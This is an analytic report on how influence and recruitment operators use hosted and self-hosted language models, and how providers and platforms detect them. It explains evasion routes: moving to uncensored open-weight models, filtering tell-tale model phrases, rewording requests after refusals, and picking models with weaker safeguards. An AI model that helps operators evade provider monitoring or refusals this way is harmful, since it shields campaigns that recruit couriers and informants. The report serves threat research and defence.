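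A ban does more damage when AI companies share tips, because the operator may lose its spare provider along with the first one. After OpenAI told Anthropic about suspected repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, Anthropic found a Kenyan operator who was mass-producing political posts. Anthropic also shared its findings on the dating apps with the other AI labs whose models the studio had used.

An operator who switches providers after a ban is sometimes still using the first provider's model. Over ten days, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. One user, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted person. An operator who had switched to Kimi after a ban from Claude could have been sending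 the same prompts to Anthropic through someone else's account.

### The cost of being named

A provider can also publicly name who was behind an operation. This should hurt a company that sells its services openly, and Anthropic named several. One was BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul firm that Anthropic linked to a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The operators were seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. The publicity would not have helped them win it, but Anthropic had found no evidence that they would have won it otherwise.

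In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked brochure to describe a surveillance product offered by S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an operator for building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The operator was working for S2T or on its behalf, and the platform closely matched the brochure. The bad publicity may have lost the company customers, but it evidently hadn't ended the work three years later.

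A covert recruiter who is exposed usually loses a front rather than a reputation. OpenAI named Nimbus Hub Consulting, a supposed Hong Kong consultancy whose operators were probably in mainland China. They had used ChatGPT to draft offers of paid consulting work to US state officials and policy analysts, and OpenAI judged that they might have been trying to recruit these people as sources. Someone who receives a Nimbus Hub offer today can discover this with a web search, but the operators can switch to another name.

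The people behind Nimbus Hub may have been recruiters returning after an earlier ban. Visionary Advisory Group, the front described in the previous section, was also a consultancy run by Chinese speakers who offered Americans generous fees for their expertise. OpenAI doesn't link the two, and the method is common enough that different people could easily have used it. The published evidence doesn't show whether the same people ran both.

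Publicity can also help operators improve. A threat report has to give enough detail for other companies to recognise an operation, and its operators can read the same report. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. OpenAI also found scammers instructing ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes after months of online discussion of them as a sign of AI writing.

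### Where bans and refusals worked

A ban works best when it stops a campaign before it reaches anyone. Anthropic came close to this with the S2T platform by banning the account during the pilot. The result is less certain for Nimbus Hub, because OpenAI saw no evidence of replies to the Nimbus Hub offers but couldn't tell whether the operators had sent them.

Anthropic also says it acted early against LKM Company, a French advertising agency that it linked to about 70 fake news sites, before the network had built a real audience. But the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It was active by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so it ran for at least eleven weeks. Most of the influence content Anthropic finds attracts little genuine interest anyway, so it is hard to know how much of an audience the ban prevented.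 Eleven weeks would be a long time for a recruitment campaign, which needs only thirty couriers rather than a mass audience.

Even without a ban, refusals and classifiers sometimes limit what an operator can get from a hosted model. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist resorted to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may have spared those people serious harm. Refusals hindered the operator of the Malaysian platform less, because the operator negotiated milder wording after each one and continued building much the same thing.

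Automated safeguards had a stronger effect in biology and cybersecurity. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help and some help with study design. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, stopped trying to extract cyber capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because its staff thought those two had weaker safeguards. Nobody has reported a similar barrier for recruiters, and it is hard to see how a classifier could block job offers on the best models without inconveniencing employers who use them.

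Zhipu and the virology platform both left a strict model for a more permissive one, but the models they are known to have moved to were run by other companies. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement may have switched to a self-hosted one. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI says the wider programme used locally deployed Chinese models, but doesn't say which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT for this campaign. The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days.

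### How long an interruption lasts

The virology platform took days to regain access to the same provider, and it is the only case here with even a rough date for doing so. Alibaba's switch may have been quicker. Stop News was back on ChatGPT within a year, but the timing isn't known much more precisely. An experienced operator who keeps the campaign's files outside the account and knows a reseller would probably lose days rather than months. A first-time recruiter with one account and no contacts could lose much more time, or give up.

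There is no figure for recruitment itself. Anthropic reports no return by the operator who sought informants in Syria, and says it is watching for one. That operator may have stopped, moved to another model or come back unnoticed. Published cases are a poor guide to which is most likely, because providers can't report returns they miss and have nothing to report when an operator quits.

A campaign can also continue while it has no account. A Chinese influence network that OpenAI calls "Nine—emdash Line" was still posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts. A recruiter who speaks the targets' language could write the messages by hand for a few days. The Chinese-speaking operator who sought informants in Syria would have struggled to do this because they depended on Claude for Arabic.

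No source measures what share of banned operators return, what replacement access costs them, how many recruits lose interest while they are away, or how much time usually passes between bans. Anthropic was still banning accounts connected to the virology platform when it published its report in September 2026, about four months after the first ban, but it doesn't say how long any of the new accounts lasted. The time between bans matters as much as the length of each interruption. Losing three days a year would be a nuisance to the courier campaign, but losing three days every week would probably make it unworkable.

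## What is known of campaigns that run on self-hosted models?

An operator who keeps losing accounts can give up hosted models. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company had seen this happen. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, some actors moved to open-source (here meaning open-weight) models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction.

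Klein's remark is the most direct statement from a provider that enforcement pushes operators elsewhere, but it was about government surveillance, not recruitment. Axios paraphrases the remark and doesn't say how many actors moved, which models they chose or how they fared afterwards. Some may have paid a hosting company instead of self-hosting.

The documented cases of self-hosting concern surveillance and propaganda too. They are still relevant to recruitment because they show how outsiders learn about a model when no provider receives its prompts. Usually the operator made a mistake or did some other part of the work where people could see it.

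### Self-hosted systems built with a provider's help

Anthropic learned of one self-hosted system, Lakana 360, because its developer, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, was using Claude to build it. Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, infer secret meetings and flag anyone who uses encryption. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number the service enters. The developer designed the platform to get around Mali's requirement for a court order to disclose certain records.

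The platform runs entirely on the customer's premises. In Anthropic's account, it used local models to write the dossiers, and a consultant used Claude to write the software. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work on Claude but had no effect on the platform already in use. Axios mentions Mali straight after Klein's remark about friction, but Anthropic doesn't describe a customer changing models because of a ban. It also doesn't name the local models or say how good the dossiers are.

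A recruiter could divide the work in the same way. The operator of the courier campaign might ask Claude to write a program that manages a hundred chats, then connect it to a model on a home computer. Anthropic would see the code and any dispatchers' names left in it, but none of the conversations. If Anthropic banned the operator after the program was working, the operator would lose Claude's help with repairs and improvements but could keep recruiting.

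An operation's internal reports can also reveal its use of self-hosted models. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to help smear the politician Sanae Takaichi also had it polish regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Another draft gave a figure of 300 people working on influence operations in the province. The reports described using AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, and write content.

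OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models, and officials have reasons to exaggerate when they report to their superiors. Even if the claim is true, experimenting with a model is not the same as running a campaign on it. OpenAI had better evidence that the smear campaign was real. It searched for a hashtag from one of the reports, an awkward Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025. One X account that used the hashtag had insulted a Chinese dissident ten months earlier, which connected the campaign to older harassment. OpenAI judged that its own models had probably not produced the posts, but nothing in the posts showed which model had.

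The status report also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. This is the closest any of these self-hosting cases comes to recruitment. OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the requests, whether a model helped, or whether any influencer agreed.

OpenAI says it had previously caught other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails. Like the Malian consultant, they drew a provider's attention because they still used hosted models. An operator who never opens a hosted account avoids this risk, but has to write software and reports some other way.

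### Model text left in public posts

Researchers without access to any provider's records have identified models from text that operators posted by accident. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University traced a network of at least 686 fake accounts on X that replied to real users, mostly in support of Republican candidates in that year's US elections. The researchers learned most of what they know about the network's use of AI from such accidental posts.

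In May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June, posts began to include the name of Dolphin, an open-weight model that its creator, Eric Hartford, had tuned to refuse less. Some also contained parts of the network's instructions. One instruction was to obey the user so that no kittens would be harmed and the model and its mother would each receive a $2,000 tip. The wording closely matched a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) that Hartford had published on his blog. Linvill and Warren could therefore identify the model and much of its system prompt without seeing the operator's computer.

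The researchers could not tell where the model ran. The posts would have looked the same whether the operator installed Dolphin on its own hardware or paid a hosting company to run it. The researchers also didn't establish why the network stopped using OpenAI's models. They say the operator chose Dolphin to avoid the usual ethical limits, which is plausible given the system prompt, but they don't mention a ban.

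The change of model evidently didn't slow the network. Its output rose sharply from mid-June, although the presidential debate later that month may explain much of the increase. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any of the accounts. The network produced more than 130,000 posts in all, which by mid-September had received 5,584 reposts and likes, about one for every 23 posts. Linvill told Axios (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*, 2024) that such posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters.

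Elise Thomas, an open-source intelligence researcher, used similar evidence when she found several dozen AI-run accounts supporting Donald Trump on X. She told DW (*AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election*, 2024) that she first got a sense of how the accounts looked, then confirmed her suspicions by searching for "refusals and confessions", posts in which a model declines a request or identifies itself as a model.

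Such posts appear when a program publishes a model's output without anyone reading it first. An operator can prevent many of them by having the program block messages containing phrases such as "language model" or "the user's request". Leftover text is therefore good evidence against careless operators, but its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the messages.

It is also much less useful against recruiters. Thomas could search X because the posts were public, but a dispatcher sends a message about a parcel job to one person. If the message ends with a note about kittens, only the target and perhaps the platform can see it. The target may well become suspicious and stop replying, but an outside researcher will learn of the note only if the target shares a screenshot. Public job advertisements are an exception because anyone can search them.

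On the other hand, recruiters have more chances to make mistakes. The X accounts never answered replies, so each message stood alone. A recruiter has to answer questions for days, and targets can ask anything, including whether they are talking to a machine.

### CopyCop's servers

The strongest public evidence of a self-hosted model concerns CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. CopyCop set up about 300 sites between January and mid-September 2025.

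Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) collects several pieces of evidence of self-hosting. Dougan said in a French television interview that he used his own models, and the footage showed a script with a function called "restart_ollama". Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own hardware. In March 2025, a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with such models, appeared on a website linked to Dougan. That website almost certainly shared a server address in Russia with some of CopyCop's fake news sites. The US Treasury and the *Washington Post* had also reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's model servers.

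At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no very good model existed for amplifying Russian news and that models needed training without Western bias. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to further train Western models, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. Because he complained about what the models would write, not about lost accounts, CopyCop is weak evidence that bans drive operators to self-host.

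Recorded Future is less certain which model CopyCop uses. In February 2025, one of the fake American sites published an article containing a leftover note from the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future looked for uncensored Llama models with a similar knowledge cutoff and named the two most popular as likely candidates. The dates don't match exactly, and models' statements about their own cutoffs are often wrong. Popularity is also a poor guide to what Dougan would choose, particularly if he was training his own version.

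The notes suggest that the model was hard to manage. One contains a complaint that the source text was unclear and a question about what to put in the JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, so a self-hosted model may leave more of these traces. That is plausible, but the network on X had also leaked a model's self-introduction while it was using OpenAI.

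Self-hosting did little to hide the rest of CopyCop, because Recorded Future linked new sites to the network mainly through hosting and registration records, which don't depend on where the model runs. For example, CopyCop registered 35 sites aimed at Americans on a single day in January 2025, and almost certainly put them all on one rented server. It also used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register clusters of French sites. The courier campaign would create similar records if its fictional delivery firm needed a website, and more if the operator set up a new firm in every city.

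CopyCop is unusual because Dougan is so talkative. He courts attention and once registered a parody of NewsGuard, which had reported on him. A recruiter seeking informants would be very unlikely to demonstrate the software on television.

### Model servers open to the internet

Some self-hosted models are visible to anyone who scans the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes this setting and doesn't restrict access another way, strangers can connect to the model and sometimes read its system prompt.

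Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, searched for these exposed servers. *Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails* puts the total at more than 175,000 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The researchers could read system prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and LexisNexis reports that 7.5% of those prompts could potentially enable harmful activity. If the same proportions applied to machines, that would be about 3,300 of them:

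175,000 × 0.25 × 0.075 ≈ 3,300

This is only a rough guide, because one machine can run several models and the other three quarters may have different prompts. A prompt that could enable harm also doesn't prove that anyone used it for harm. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) goes further and states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't list recruitment among these uses.

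The 7.5% could easily leave out recruiters. A system prompt for the courier campaign might tell the model to pose as a cheerful dispatcher, keep messages short, and ask whether the applicant has a bicycle. A researcher sorting thousands of prompts would have no reason to mark it as harmful. But if the prompt also told the model never to reveal who was paying and to drop anyone who mentioned the police, the researcher would have some of the evidence that a provider gets from a hosted account. Of the traces discussed here, only an exposed server can reveal the instructions before the campaign contacts anyone.

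Finding the server doesn't necessarily identify the recruiter. Strangers can use an exposed model, so a recruiter could send prompts to someone else's machine, and the owner may never notice. The recruiter would save the cost of hardware but risk the owner reading the recruits' messages. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* also found that most of the machines ran the same handful of models in identical formats. A message's style may therefore help identify the model, but thousands of other people will be running the same one.

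Many of the machines are on home internet connections, where no cloud company can suspend the user. Nearly half can call tools, so the model can run code or operate other software as well as return text. A recruiter could use such a setup to send messages and update a list of candidates automatically.

An operator can avoid this kind of discovery by keeping Ollama's default setting. The study is therefore informative mainly about people who misconfigure their servers, and the 175,000 exposed machines are no basis for estimating how many hidden ones there are.

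### Rental records and fully local models

A rental company's customer and payment records could also expose a self-hosted campaign. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that unusual bills and purchases of computing power could help reveal an escaped AI system, but they warn that such spending is hard to tell apart from ordinary automated activity. A recruiter would be even harder to spot, since they may need only one modest machine and have a normal bill.

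No rental company is known to have discovered any of the campaigns described here. Anthropic reports that a group of freelance drone developers in Russia rented a machine with graphics processors to train models, but it was Anthropic that investigated them, because they were using Claude. Rental records are probably more useful once the police have a suspect. A courier's phone might lead them to the dispatcher's account and then to a server, and the rental company could tell them who paid for it.

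An operator who runs the model on hardware at home leaves no rental records either, and Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can see very little. The experts they interviewed had the most confidence in watching for network traffic to the companies that run models. A self-hosted model produces no such traffic, so this method would not detect it.

CopyCop and the other cases are consistent with this conclusion. Investigators found avoidable mistakes: an account with a provider, a careless post, a login page or a badly configured server. Nobody detected a self-hosted model merely because it was running. An operator who avoided these mistakes would still have to message people through a platform.

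The people who receive the messages are the remaining source of evidence. Bollinger and colleagues rate conversations that users share publicly as easy to collect and valuable. They cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. Someone could collect recruiters' messages in a similar way and look for the same delivery firm under different names.

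A collection of chats from recruitment campaigns would probably be much smaller than the Observatory's. The people in the Observatory's transcripts generally knew they were using a chatbot and were happy to post what it did. A courier may not know that a model wrote the messages, and may have good reason not to publish evidence of a job that turned out to be illegal. People who declined the job have less to fear, but they may have deleted the chat.

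### The missing recruitment case

None of these investigations documents a recruitment campaign that ran on a self-hosted model. The operator who sought informants in Syria used Claude, and the people behind Visionary Advisory Group, Nimbus Hub and the laptop-hosting scheme used ChatGPT.

One possible explanation is that recruiters have had little reason to leave hosted models. Those models helped them a good deal, and the recruiters may not have wanted to maintain a server, at least until their first ban.

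Another possible explanation is that some recruiters have already switched to self-hosted models and nobody has noticed. AI providers published most of the known recruitment cases, and they can see a self-hosted campaign only when its operator also uses a hosted model. The researchers who uncovered CopyCop and the bots on X could start from public websites and posts, but a recruiter's conversations are private. The published record would look much the same under either explanation, so the lack of a known case is very weak evidence about how many recruiters self-host.

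## What does an operator gain and give up by self-hosting?

An operator who self-hosts gets a model that no provider can monitor or switch off, but must choose among open-weight models, find hardware and keep everything running. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that covert operations can't rely on other people's servers, because the owner may discover their aims and targets or cut them off. The recruiters in the published cases relied on such servers anyway. They may have misjudged the risk or decided that a hosted model was worth an occasional ban.

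Beginners gain more from avoiding bans than experienced operators, who can usually recover from a ban quickly. But beginners are also more likely to struggle with running a server.

Keeping prompts out of a provider's logs probably matters more to someone recruiting informants than to someone hiring couriers, whose prompts reveal much less. Anthropic shares what it learns about misuse with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, so the logs can be used against an operator even after the account is closed. An operator who self-hosts can delete the prompts, unless the police have already seized the disk.

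A self-hosted model also stays the same for as long as the operator wants. Olejnik points out that providers change and withdraw their models, as OpenAI did with a preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. The advantage is small, but a recruiter who has been writing to people for weeks has some reason to want a consistent style.

### Fewer refusals

The compliance rates given earlier, 19.2% for unmodified open-weight models and 80% for safety-modified ones, come from Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 classified the answers by whether the model had complied, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

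Unmodified models complied with almost none of the prompts for harmful instructions, which include requests to design phishing scripts, while modified models complied with more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, so an operator with a modest machine can have a model that refuses as little as a much larger one. Operators who want a modified model would usually have to run it themselves, because Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter in October 2025.

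However, even an unmodified model would not refuse most of a recruiter's prompts. In the Syrian case, the recruiter would have needed a modified model only for the few tasks that Claude declined, a fairly small part of the work.

Hosted models also vary widely in what they refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked media. Each claim was requested in four ways, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. A model counted as complying if its answer repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. The researchers also tested the models on 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, to see which ones avoided politics altogether.

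| Model | Weights | Complied with state-media claims | Complied with benign claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 44.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 63.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 66.5% | 91% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 75.6% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | Open | 90.7% | 96% |

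The published compliance rates average about 39% for the eight closed models and 71% for the nine open-weight ones. A propagandist would meet fewer refusals on a typical open-weight model, even without modifying it. But they could get most of the same benefit by switching from Claude to Gemini, without buying any hardware. They wouldn't need an elaborate cover story either, since the plain request had the highest compliance rate across the models.

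The results for benign claims are probably a better guide to recruitment, because an offer of a parcel job looks much more like an ordinary post than like a false claim about biological weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 95% of the benign requests, which leaves little room for self-hosting to increase compliance.

The benchmark may understate how many refusals an operator avoids by self-hosting, because Quelle and colleagues reached every model, including the open-weight ones, through OpenRouter. Moonshot runs a content filter on its own Kimi service that blocked 55 of 200 prompts containing factual claims critical of China. Someone running Kimi K3 on their own machines wouldn't encounter that filter. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other refusals came from similar filters rather than the models. They tested only English prompts and expect models to comply more often in other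 languages.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most obvious drawback of self-hosting is that the operator can't use the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one capability score. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

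The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the article warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open-weight models through outside hosts that run them badly.

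Estimates for particular skills mostly fall between these figures. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture.

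This lag is unlikely to matter much to a recruiter, who doesn't need the newest model to hold a friendly conversation. In the cases it reported in September 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation campaign, so the Syrian operation and the dating apps ran on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, the best of them in October 2026 match the closed models of February to June. They are therefore probably about as capable as the models the studio used for the dating apps, which were active in April 2026.

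But many operators couldn't run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,400 GB. The most common model size Sokhansanj found was about 8 billion parameters, which takes up around 16 GB and fits on a mid-range graphics card. An operator with one such card is more than four months behind, so it matters how much less persuasive a small model is.

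### Can a small model persuade people?

Researchers have measured persuasion mainly by trying to change people's political opinions. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared open-weight models of different sizes that had all received the same additional training. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

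*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports larger experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The study measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

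Across all the models, ten times as much training computation went with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. The figure was 1.83 points among the open-weight models that had received the same conversational training. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, took about 50 times as much computation to train as the 8-billion-parameter version. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, the larger model should therefore be about three points more persuasive:

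1.83 × log₁₀(50) ≈ 3.1

Additional training can matter as much as size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. To do this, they had the model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model (a second model trained to predict changes in opinion) chose one.

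Olejnik cites this result as evidence that small open-weight models can be highly persuasive. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 other conversations. An operator who copied the arrangement would have to send every conversation to OpenAI, which would defeat the purpose of self-hosting. To avoid this, they would need an open-weight reward model and a large set of conversations, with records of how far each one changed someone's mind. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations would be easier, but it produced no significant gain.

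*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The study used only closed models, which beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

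An AI recruiter that pretends to be human faces much the same limits on speed and length, because a person wouldn't answer every question within a second and at 300 words. It therefore gives up much of the advantage of a strong hosted model, wherever it runs. Short messages may also narrow the gap between large and small models, though neither set of experiments tested this. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best human persuaders in the study.

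The 2025 experiments tested political persuasion, which differs from getting someone to carry a parcel. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, while personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. A potential courier is more interested in the pay and whether the job is real. Someone recruiting informants may rely on a target's debts or relatives, which the experiments could not reproduce. The 2026 experiments came closer to recruitment when the AI sought real donations to Save the Children, and it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. No open-weight model was tested, so it isn't known whether a small one would have done as well.

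Olejnik tested whether four small models running on consumer hardware could keep up a persona. They included versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 30 billion parameters. Each model replied to 180 Reddit discussions as eight different political personas, for a total of 11,520 replies. The persona explained more of the variation in behaviour than the model did, which suggests that an operator can switch models without losing the dispatcher's persona.

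That evidence is weaker than the persuasion results. Olejnik didn't measure whether the replies convinced anyone, and each reply stood alone, whereas a recruiter has to remember what a target said days earlier. The judge model was a version of Qwen, one of the models under test, and no human checked its scores.

A small model is probably good enough for a simple job offer in English. Using one is riskier when operators can't read the target's language, as in the Syrian operation, because they may not notice that the model has the dialect wrong. All the persuasion experiments with open-weight models described here in detail took place in Britain, so they provide little evidence about Syrian Arabic. Even where a small model is less persuasive, the campaign is worse off only if it loses more recruits that way than it would have lost through bans, which depends on how often bans happen.

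### The hardware for 2.36 million messages

The dating-app operation GTG-15001 gives an idea of how much hardware a very large campaign would need. Its 2.36 million Claude messages in two weeks come to about two per second:

2,360,000 / (14 × 24 × 60 × 60) ≈ 1.95

The rest of the estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose that each message is about 75 words long, or 100 tokens, and that before writing it the model reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation. At two messages per second, it would process 4,200 tokens per second. A standard approximation is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this gives:

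4,200 × 2 × 8 billion ≈ 67 trillion operations per second

Conversations aren't spread evenly over the day, so suppose that demand in the busiest hours is three times the average, or about 200 trillion operations per second. Suppose also that a data-centre graphics card sustains 400 trillion and rents for $3 an hour. The table applies the same assumptions to larger models that use all their parameters for every token.

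| Model size | Operations per second at busy times | Cards | Rent for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 200 trillion | 1 | About $1,000 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,800 trillion | 5 | About $5,000 |
| 405 billion parameters | 10,000 trillion | 26 | About $26,000 |

The studio's personas talked to at least 25,000 people, so the cost would be about 4 cents per person with the smallest model and a dollar with the largest. These estimates could easily be off by several times. Software that saves its earlier calculations would make the reading much cheaper, while a badly configured server would waste much of the hardware's capacity. A very large model also needs many cards just to hold its weights. Kimi K3 would need about eighteen 80 GB cards, costing about $18,000 for two weeks, not counting memory for the conversations.

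Almost no recruitment campaign would need this much. The courier campaign, with a hundred open conversations and eight replies a day in each, sends one message every 108 seconds. A single graphics card in a home computer could write those replies with time to spare, so a small group wouldn't need to rent anything. The group could also afford to run the smallest model at the scale of the dating apps, but spending $26,000 every two weeks would be a serious expense.

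A firm like the dating-app studio could pay even the largest of these bills if it were profitable, and a state could pay them easily. Hardware costs therefore limit which model a small group can run, but they are unlikely to stop anyone from running a recruitment campaign.

### Upkeep, voice and long tasks

The time self-hosting takes may be a bigger burden on the operator than the price of the hardware. A hosted service's staff repair the servers and update the software. A self-hosting operator has to do this work or pay someone else to do it, and a hired technician is one more person who knows about the campaign.

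The operator also has to catch faulty messages before they reach a target. In Sokhansanj's tests, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsensical and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced no errors. At the same combined rate, about 26 of the courier campaign's 800 daily messages would be faulty. The rate would probably be lower for short, friendly messages than for Sokhansanj's unsafe prompts, and software could catch blank or repetitive answers. But some recruits will still get faulty replies unless the operator fixes the problem or chooses a more reliable model.

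Hosted models are also still better at long, lightly supervised tasks, such as building and repairing the software that runs a campaign, but their advantage is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. A recruiter with a small graphics card can't run models that large, and may still prefer to have a hosted model write the software, as the consultant in Mali did.

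It is less clear how much an operator gives up in voice and video, because estimates of the open-weight lag don't measure live calls. Any campaign that relies on text has a problem when a target asks to speak to the dispatcher. The dating-app studio used Claude and still hired people to appear on video. A self-hosting operator could also hire people, or use a hosted service for the calls, but the provider could then monitor the calls and close the account.

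## How do platforms detect recruiters, and do they need the provider's help?

A self-hosting operator still has to contact targets on a platform, which can close the operator's accounts. The platform knows how old each account is, which device and network it uses, and how many strangers it has written to, even though it may not know which model, if any, writes the messages. This account information would be the same whether the operator used Claude or a downloaded model.

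### Accounts, devices and contacts

A platform can start looking for recruiters when they register. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 mass-produced Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. The accounts had hardly posted anything. Meta thinks their makers were letting them age so that they would look legitimate by the time scammers used them. With so little activity to examine, Meta relied on registration data and on the account names, which a program had apparently assembled from Hindi letters without regard for the language.

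This was limited pre-launch detection, because Meta learned that somebody was stockpiling accounts but not what any buyer planned to do with them.

Another, much busier network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. It filled Facebook groups with AI-generated images, told people who responded that they had won a prize, and then asked for a fee. The accounts appeared to be in many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them. Better images wouldn't have changed the number of devices, though they might have fooled more people. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. The posts also contained coded strings, which the operators probably used to track their results.

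The pattern of contacts is harder for a recruiter to hide, because recruiting means writing to people. If one stranger in fifty agrees to carry a parcel, the courier campaign has to approach 1,500 people to find its thirty couriers. Five dispatcher accounts could do this in a month if each wrote to ten strangers a day, but very few ordinary users do that. The platform can also see how many of those strangers ignore, block or report the dispatcher.

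The operator could use fifty accounts instead, each approaching one new person a day. Each account would then look fairly normal, but the operator would have to obtain all fifty and stop them from sharing devices, phone numbers and photographs. A more persuasive model would reduce the number of strangers the campaign has to approach, but the choice of model otherwise makes no difference to this problem.

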